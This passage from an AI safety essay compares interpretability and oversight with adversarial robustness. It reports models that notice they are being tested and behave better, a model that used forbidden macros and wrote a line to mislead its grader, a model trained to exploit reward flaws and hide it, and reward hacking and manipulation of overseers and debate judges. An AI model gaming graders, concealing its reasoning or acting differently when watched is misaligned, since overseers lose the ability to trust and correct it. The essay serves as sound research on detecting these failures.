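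In another case, which was harder to interpret, Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some explanations referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They then used a separate method to estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. The results indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

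Interpretability researchers can misread their evidence, as in any science. But when nobody is trying to mislead them, their mistakes aren't concentrated in the cases they forgot to check, and a second method with different weaknesses has a good chance of exposing those mistakes. Robustness researchers can't rely on this, because an attacker looks for the case that every test missed.

### Networks trained against the tool

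Training a network to satisfy an interpretability tool can make the tool worse at detecting what its designers built it to find. Dubach raises this worry in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* about natural language autoencoders, a two-model tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. If developers rewarded a model for activations that look harmless, they would encourage it to satisfy the tool, which would then be less useful for audits.

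Developers can avoid this because they decide what goes into training. They can train the model on other signals and use the tool only to inspect the result, so that its output never affects the reward. Robustness researchers can't do the same, because they don't control whether attackers study the defence.

Keeping interpretability tools separate from training is harder in practice than in principle. A developer who audits a model, retrains it when the audit finds something, and repeats this until the audit finds nothing has let the tool influence the resulting model. I think this is a much weaker pressure than using the tool as a reward, because a few decisions by people carry far less information about the tool than millions of automatic updates do. It is still a reason to keep some tools for a final check. Natural language autoencoders have some protection for now because they write around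 500 tokens about each activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider too much computation to do for every token during a large training run. Probes and sparse autoencoders need little enough compute to be used that way, so only a deliberate policy keeps them out of training.

A developer can also train a network to be easier to read. Dingeto added small predictors to Pythia-160M, a small language model, during further training and rewarded the network for keeping certain facts about the text readable from its activations, such as which of a chosen set of words had appeared. Because the reward depended on known facts, making the activations look harmless wouldn't have increased it. Dingeto then tested the network with new probes that weren't used in the training. Given a true and a false claim about those facts, the new probes scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared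 with 82% for probes on a network without the extra training.

A harder test used explanations edited to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probes still separated true claims from false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51%, no better than chance, on the ordinary network. Any decline in ordinary language modelling was too small to measure reliably. The method works for facts that a developer can label in advance, but nobody has comparable labels for whether a model intends to deceive its users.

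### Models that recognise a test

A model could also mislead the researcher without any training against the tool, if it recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment at all in Anthropic's tests for it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model was much better than its predecessors at noticing when it was being tested.

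Anthropic's researchers dealt with this simply. They told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user, recorded its activations on each, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it ran, it apparently stopped treating the scenarios as tests, and they could look for misaligned behaviour again. Nanda contrasts this with more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, which didn't help here. I suspect such a crude method worked because nothing in the model's training had pushed against it.

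Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not mention. They chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the verbaliser explain the activation at each one, and used another language model as a judge of whether any explanation showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with that judge 97% of the time. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one response, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an explanation read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

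Signs that the model was aware of being tested appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In ordinary conversations with users, the rate was below 1%.

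There is no ground truth for what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether their measurements changed as expected. One check was the difference in measured awareness between tests and real use. In another, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a "this is a test" direction, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. This is partly circular, since they changed the same activations that the verbaliser then described. The last check, which avoids this problem, was to rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

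The three checks are good evidence that the tool detects something real, but not that it measures the amount correctly. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the explanations of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another.

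A model that recognises tests is therefore a problem mainly for people who judge it by its behaviour. Interpretability researchers can look for that recognition in the activations, and they have found it at least twice. Interpretability also helped in a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Its instructions forbade macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Explanations of its activations described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, and the model's written output contained none of that reasoning.

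A model can work against interpretability researchers indirectly, because they often confirm a finding by checking how the model behaves, and a model that recognises the check may behave differently. A model that could detect when someone was reading its activations and change them in response would be a more serious problem, but these experiments did not test for that ability.

### Outsiders who choose the inputs

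A company might screen requests by blocking any that activate features related to, for example, dangerous biology. Users then move last, as attackers do in robustness research, and can try many wordings and keep whichever gets through.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) measured how stable features are under this kind of pressure. They tested five small language models with published sparse autoencoders: OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. For every model except DeepSeek's, they also tested transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a step of the model's computation instead of copying its activations.

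They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and paraphrased the text before it at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, and a medium one replaced every content word. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrote the sentence around the chosen word. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after, using the Jaccard index

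$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the lowest score that Ladner and Althoff's attack produced in any layer of each model.

| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
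| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

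Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, which match the GPT-2 autoencoder, the one with the lowest scores. Scores averaged over layers were higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.79 for minor paraphrases and from 0.13 to 0.54 for major ones. Even a score of 0.54 means that about 6 of the original 20 features have dropped out of the list.

These scores don't come directly from the paraphrases, which makes them harder to apply to real attackers. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the paraphrases produced and drew the smallest box around them, with one dimension for each number in the activation. They searched the whole box for the point that changed the features most. A box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of points, and there may be no sentence that produces the one the search found.

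Their main example has this weakness too. It is a request about growing a culture in a laboratory, in which "someone" can be replaced with "somebody". Four of the eight most active features related to biology on the original wording, and none did at the point the search found. The search didn't establish that writing "somebody" has this effect. It also looked only for a point where the biology features were inactive, while a real attacker needs the model to understand and answer the request too.

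Ladner and Althoff also tried to guarantee that an autoencoder stays close to the model it describes. They used software that can prove a statement about every point in a box at once. For a sparse autoencoder, the statement is

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\mathrm{SAE}(h)$ is the autoencoder's copy of it, and $\delta$ is the largest error allowed in any single number. A smaller proven $\delta$ is a stronger guarantee. With the original tools, the errors were large and grew in later layers. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of the GPT-2 autoencoders to keep its errors small across the whole box (verification-aware training), the proven bound fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also had about 14 features active at a time instead of 74, at some cost in accuracy on the original sentences.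 The gain depends on the size of the box. In a separate test with very small boxes of fixed size, the same training made the bound almost three times worse.

The gain in accuracy did little to stabilize the interpretation. Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 features would stay on the list throughout the box. They suggest that the language model causes this instability, as it changed its prediction of the next word on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model processes a paraphrase differently, an accurate tool should show different features.

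This makes it unclear how much of the instability in the table comes from the tool. The 21% doesn't settle the question, because a model's activations can change a lot without changing its top prediction. It was also measured on actual paraphrases, while the scores come from the search. A better test would compare the change in the features with the change in the model's later computation at the same points. Whether the tool or the model is at fault, the results are good evidence against relying on features to screen requests from strangers. They matter much less to an auditor who chooses the test sentences, because nobody is searching the box for the worst one.

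### Models that describe activations in words

Researchers increasingly train language models to interpret neural networks, as in the investigations of Opus 4.6. Such an interpreter might be unreliable even if the network it studies hides nothing.

The simplest version is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added the activations at those positions:

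$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is an activation from the model under study and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The fraction rescales $v$ to the same size as $h$. The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before.

They then tried the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. All these models had been trained to keep the secret out of their answers, but not out of their activations.

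Oracles often make things up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that some answers were too vague to be wrong, and that oracles confidently invented details when the researchers asked for specifics. In many apparent successes, the oracle had reconstructed the nearby text from the activations and answered from that, so anyone reading the text could have given the same answer.

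Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these problems with better training data, but their oracles still often hallucinated. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but they had to discard about four-fifths of the cases.

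An oracle's training needs questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder doesn't, because its two models learn by making this error as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2\big]$$

The verbaliser $V$ turns the activation $h$ into text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. The explanation can mention Russian without anyone asking about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such unprompted statements better evidence than an oracle's answers, because a question can suggest its own answer.

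The formula contains no term for whether the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this idea on one published autoencoder. Given an explanation of the right activation and one of an activation from another conversation, the reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Dingeto changed specific claims in another autoencoder's explanations one at a time and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of them, although this method probably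 misses some effects.

False claims are also very common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations from the four autoencoders Anthropic had published for open models against the text the models were reading. For each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name, and the explanation replaced it with several invented ones. The percentage overstates the problem a little, because a correct claim about what the model was planning to write next might also have no support in the text.

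These explanations were still useful. Another language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations usually got the theme right and the details wrong, which helps to explain how both results can hold. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers advise reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

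One such method is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme and, according to the explanation, planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is much better evidence that the plan was real than the explanation alone, but since the edit worked only about half the time, the explanation could still be wrong about what the activation contained.

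Since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, it might also inherit any tendency to conceal information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in effect tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They made the verbaliser from this model and gave it to an automated auditor that had no access to the training data behind the model's hidden aim. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The verbaliser could therefore reveal what the model had been trained to conceal, though the auditor still failed in most attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some of its contents into words, such as the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

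## Does training turn the supervised model into an adversary of its overseer?

Training makes the supervised model adversarial toward its overseer to some extent, because it also rewards work that the overseer approves by mistake. This can happen even if the model has no hostile intent and doesn't represent that an overseer exists. Interpretability researchers can usually avoid putting this pressure on their tools by keeping them out of training, but an overseer that supplies the reward is part of training by definition. Developers can control how strong the pressure is, though, unlike people defending an image classifier against outsiders.

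### How selection finds an overseer's mistakes

The simplest way to optimise against an overseer is best-of-n sampling. The model produces n outputs, the overseer scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and the overseer mistakenly scores each of these above every good output. The developer then keeps a bad output whenever the n outputs include at least one, which happens with probability

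$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

This probability is 1% for a single output, 63% for the best of 100, and more than 99.99% for the best of 1,000. The model is the same in all three cases, so the increase comes only from more searching.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent draws from an unchanging model, that the overseer makes the same mistake every time, and that no other output scores as high as the bad ones. Two variations show that the last assumption matters a great deal. In the first, another 9% of outputs are good and tie with the bad ones for the top score, and the developer picks among the tied outputs at random. In the second, 0.1% of outputs are good and score higher than the bad ones.

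| Number of outputs | Bad outputs score highest | Some good outputs tie | A few good outputs score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 57% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10% | 37% |
| 5,000 | over 99.99% | 10% | 0.7% |

With ties, the chance of keeping a bad output levels off at 10%. When a few good outputs score higher, more searching first raises that chance sharply and later brings it close to zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change with more searching: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. An overseer's mistakes do damage when they favour the outputs that selection picks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an overseer that adds the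 same constant to every score. Its scores are wrong, but selecting by them does no harm because the ranking is right.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on such scores, also changes the model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often after each update. If each update doubled the odds of a bad output, the share of bad outputs would rise from 1% to more than half in seven updates.

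In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had a language model review software patches with written descriptions. They isolated the effect of selection by keeping each patch fixed and varying only its description. When an adversary wrote eight descriptions of each patch and submitted the one that the reviewer scored best, the share of defective patches that got through rose from 12% to 44%. A single honest description made the reviewer more accurate, so the researchers attribute the increase to selection.

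Ordinary attempts to improve a model can have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote one model's instructions while a second model graded the first one's explanations. The grader weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimiser ended up with instructions that put keyword-filled boilerplate before every explanation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives figures for this kind of mimicry from work by Wahi, in which the score for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while precision at identifying defects did not improve.

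In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a score for surface features of its answers, with no penalty for failing to reach a conclusion. The share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. The few answers the model still gave were at least as accurate as before, so it had probably kept its legal ability.

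### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this process can go before it does harm. The overseer was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each one, and used the large model to measure true quality. The smaller model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

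They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the improvement in true quality followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

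The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they erode. Both vary by training method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the harm.

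The fall in quality requires errors that get worse as the outputs move away from what the overseer saw in training. Random error in the scores isn't enough. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the score is real improvement, so quality keeps rising. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, since they confidently label huge numbers of inputs unlike any real photograph.

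If the supervised model were acting as an adversary, a more capable model should exploit the overseer faster. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this when they compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. They also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the overseer, which theirs could not.

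Later work has found the same problem elsewhere. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school-level maths problems rose and then fell as best-of-n sampling drew more candidates. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic as n grew.

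Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved one for a simplified model. If an overseer learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of outputs, and training may move the supervised model by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

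$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among outputs and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit, and it may start to exploit the overseer's mistakes. For best-of-n sampling $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from at most about ten times as many outputs. The possible gain grows far more slowly. Doubling the limit that 1,000 relevant comparisons allow would take about a trillion.

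The proof assumes that the quality of each output is independent of every other, so a judgment about one answer carries no information about a similar answer. Real reward models do generalise between similar answers, which might make the rule too pessimistic. It fitted the experiments well all the same. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained overseers with up to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest overseer, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. (Growth with $\log M$ did almost as well as the predicted form, at 99.0%.)

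### Overseers as vulnerable models

FAR.AI argues that oversight depends on robustness because overseers are themselves machine learning models and are vulnerable to attack. In 2023 it knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The optimiser that trains the supervised model may be simple, but a simple optimiser is enough to exploit an overseer.

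Its most striking evidence came from Go, where the whole aim of training is to be hard to beat. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. KataGo is strongly superhuman when it searches 2,048 positions. Searching more positions helped, but a later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million. This matters for oversight because several proposals would strengthen an overseer by letting it deliberate for longer or consult copies of itself.

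So an overseer can be extremely capable and still have weaknesses that a less capable opponent can learn to exploit. But the adversary's only goal was to win, with no limit on how strangely it played. A developer training a language model can penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, which rules out many strange strategies.

FAR.AI also set a modest standard for robustness, under which an overseer can have many minor weaknesses as long as it reliably catches catastrophic behaviour. In its example, a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling a block where someone has put misleading stickers on the road signs, and −10 for crashing. A car that exploits this mistake wastes the passenger's time but doesn't endanger anyone. Even by this standard, FAR.AI gave only a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms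 society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

### What developers control

A developer can limit how many outputs training searches through, while someone defending a public image classifier can't count on attackers to stop after ten attempts. If 1% of outputs are bad, choosing the best of 10 rather than the best of 100 reduces the chance of keeping a bad one from 63% to under 10%. However, the developer also gives up any real improvement the extra searching would have brought.

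Other ways of limiting optimisation involve the same trade-off, and some manage it better than others. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Soft best-of-n sampling, which picks an output at random but favours higher scores, helped modestly in *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* did better by lowering the scores of outputs unlike those the reward model usually sees. With this penalty, accuracy kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

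To stop at the right moment, a developer has to know when true quality has peaked. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the best setting, but it needs both true scores and the overseer's scores for a sample of outputs. True scores aren't available for tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

Developers can also add a second, independent check. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad outputs, so that only 0.1% of outputs are bad but still get a top score. Choosing the best of 100 then yields a bad output 9.5% of the time, and choosing the best of 1,000 brings the figure back to 63%. Developers can thus search through ten times as many outputs at the same risk. The second check helps much less if it tends to miss the same outputs as the first overseer, which FAR.AI also warns about, since inputs that fool one model often fool others.

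Optimisation makes an overseer's mistakes easier to find. If 1% of a model's outputs are bad and the overseer mistakenly scores those highest, someone who reads ten random outputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing a bad one, but someone who reads ten outputs that the overseer each scored as the best of 100 will almost certainly see one. The developer can then correct the overseer before anyone uses the model, whereas an outside attacker has no reason to show the defender their most successful attacks before using them.

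Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested how well repeated correction works. They trained a small language model against a reward model, collected new preferences on its outputs, retrained the reward model and repeated this for four rounds. As in the earlier experiments, a larger reward model replaced human judges. In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed true quality below its starting level. By the fourth, quality stayed above that level even under heavy optimisation. Retraining on the preferences from all rounds worked best. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

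Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing training into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to true quality. A second round therefore adds more than twice as much as a fourth.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted the language model from its original state each round. Models that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. FAR.AI had similarly suggested resetting the supervised model to an earlier checkpoint, so that an overseer that learns from its mistakes only has to avoid being exploited the same way twice, which is much easier than resisting every exploit the first time.

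All of these remedies rely on a better judge to supply the corrections. In the experiments, the larger reward model was right by definition, but people make mistakes. FAR.AI mentions a robot hand that learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so, because its human trainers couldn't tell the difference. New judgments from the same trainers would have reinforced this behavior.

### Debate as a remedy

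Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a judge who can't spot a model's mistakes unaided. Two models argue until their dispute narrows to something the judge can check. The first breaks its answer into simpler claims, and the second, the critic, picks which one to dispute. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

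*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that breaking claims down is necessary because a complete argument in steps a person can check may be too long even for an AI system to write out. If each claim rests on ten others and it takes six rounds to reach something checkable, the complete argument has a million elementary steps, but a debate follows only one path through it. The judge gets the right result if the critic can choose the path that leads to an error.

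Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters and judges, critics often couldn't pinpoint the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument. Their post called this the obfuscated arguments problem and offered no fix.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known efficient method can find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one assertion is false, but neither can tell which. A critic who has to guess among ten claims in each of six rounds will find a single hidden error about once in a million debates.

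### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025 no longer requires the critic to find the error. One model, the prover, still answers the question and breaks claims into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.

In each round, the prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random according to these probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true. The prover's reward for the round is

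$$\rho^{-k}\,a\,(m-\hat p)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and $m$ is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's statement $a$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number of rounds still to come is $k$, so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue, and in the last round a human judgment takes the place of $m$. A separate initial payment rewards the prover when the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

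Suppose a dishonest prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither model can tell which one it is. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. The main claim then has no chance of being true, although each subclaim has a 90% chance. Whichever subclaim the prover pursues is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover can't gain much from errors this small, so the estimator does well by reporting its uncertainty accurately.

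But a dishonest estimator could give the same response about ten claims that are all true. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A chain of ten claims that must all be true has $\rho = 10$, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certain to be false. A chain of a hundred has $\rho = 100$. But if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do, a critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

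The theorem has two parts. If the honest prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable, its expected reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. (The guarantee allows for a small share of questions on which these conditions fail.) And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

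$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that more computation can make smaller. A prover therefore earns more by answering correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so when an honest argument is unstable the protocol may reject a true answer, but it doesn't start rewarding false ones.

The estimator in the second part needs computation that depends on the prover's, multiplied by a factor that grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to rest on only a few others. The proof uses the true answers to build the estimator, so it establishes that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it. By a further theorem, the prover answers almost every question correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which the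 prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. All of these results assume that the human judgments in the last round are correct.

The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the researchers found the mistake and fixed it in the July 2026 revision.

### How the opponent in debate compares with an attacker

The critic in a debate searches for errors much as an attacker does, but the developer trains it, sets its rewards and benefits from what it finds. Its closest counterpart in robustness research is the attacker that a defender runs during adversarial training to improve the network. Adversarial training was the one approach that kept working in that field, which is encouraging for debate. But it also gave false confidence when the attack used in training was too weak, and a debate with a weak critic could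 fail in the same way.

The first debater is more like an outside attacker than the critic is. Its training rewards it for winning, and one way to win is to exploit the judge. The critic offers some protection, but only if it can explain the problem in terms the judge accepts. If people consistently get a certain kind of question wrong, both debaters will learn to go along with the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this kind of systematic human error as an unsolved problem, along with debaters hiding information in their subclaims.

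Akinwande and colleagues tested whether an opposing advocate could protect an AI judge from an attacker that adapts. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether legal documents met a list of requirements, and its decisions were compared with lawyers' assessments, which were treated as correct. It wrongly accepted 33% of the unmet requirements. When the attacker added a memo arguing that the documents met the requirements, chosen as the most persuasive of six, the figure rose to 51%. Splitting the list among separate calls to the judge reduced it to 40%, and adding an advocate to argue the opposite case for each requirement reduced it to 16%.

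The attacker then got five rounds to rewrite the memo, each time knowing which requirements the judge still rejected. By the end, the judge had wrongly accepted 39% of the unmet requirements at least once, compared with 55% without an opposing advocate. The advocate also made the judge reject 24% to 31% of the requirements that the documents did meet.

Like this attacker, a supervised model in reinforcement learning gets repeated attempts, usually far more than five, and feedback on each one. The comparison with robustness is therefore closest when a developer trains the model for a long time against an overseer that never changes. It weakens each time the developer stops training, examines the highest-scoring outputs and corrects the overseer, provided someone can recognise the mistakes.

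## Must the method work in the worst case?

Only some uses of interpretability and oversight need a method that works in the worst case. A developer needs one before declaring a model safe or letting it take irreversible actions. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour, find a flaw or supervise work that people can correct later can accept occasional mistakes. This matters because the worst-case requirement seems to be much of what makes robustness research difficult.

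### Between the average and the worst case

Take one photograph and a set of small changes to it. Let $\ell(\delta)$ be a classifier's loss after the change $\delta$, and let $\mu$ be a distribution from which changes come at random. The average-case and worst-case risks for this photograph are

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\delta)\big] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\delta}\,\ell(\delta)$$

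Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both on one scale, the $q$-norm:

$$R_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

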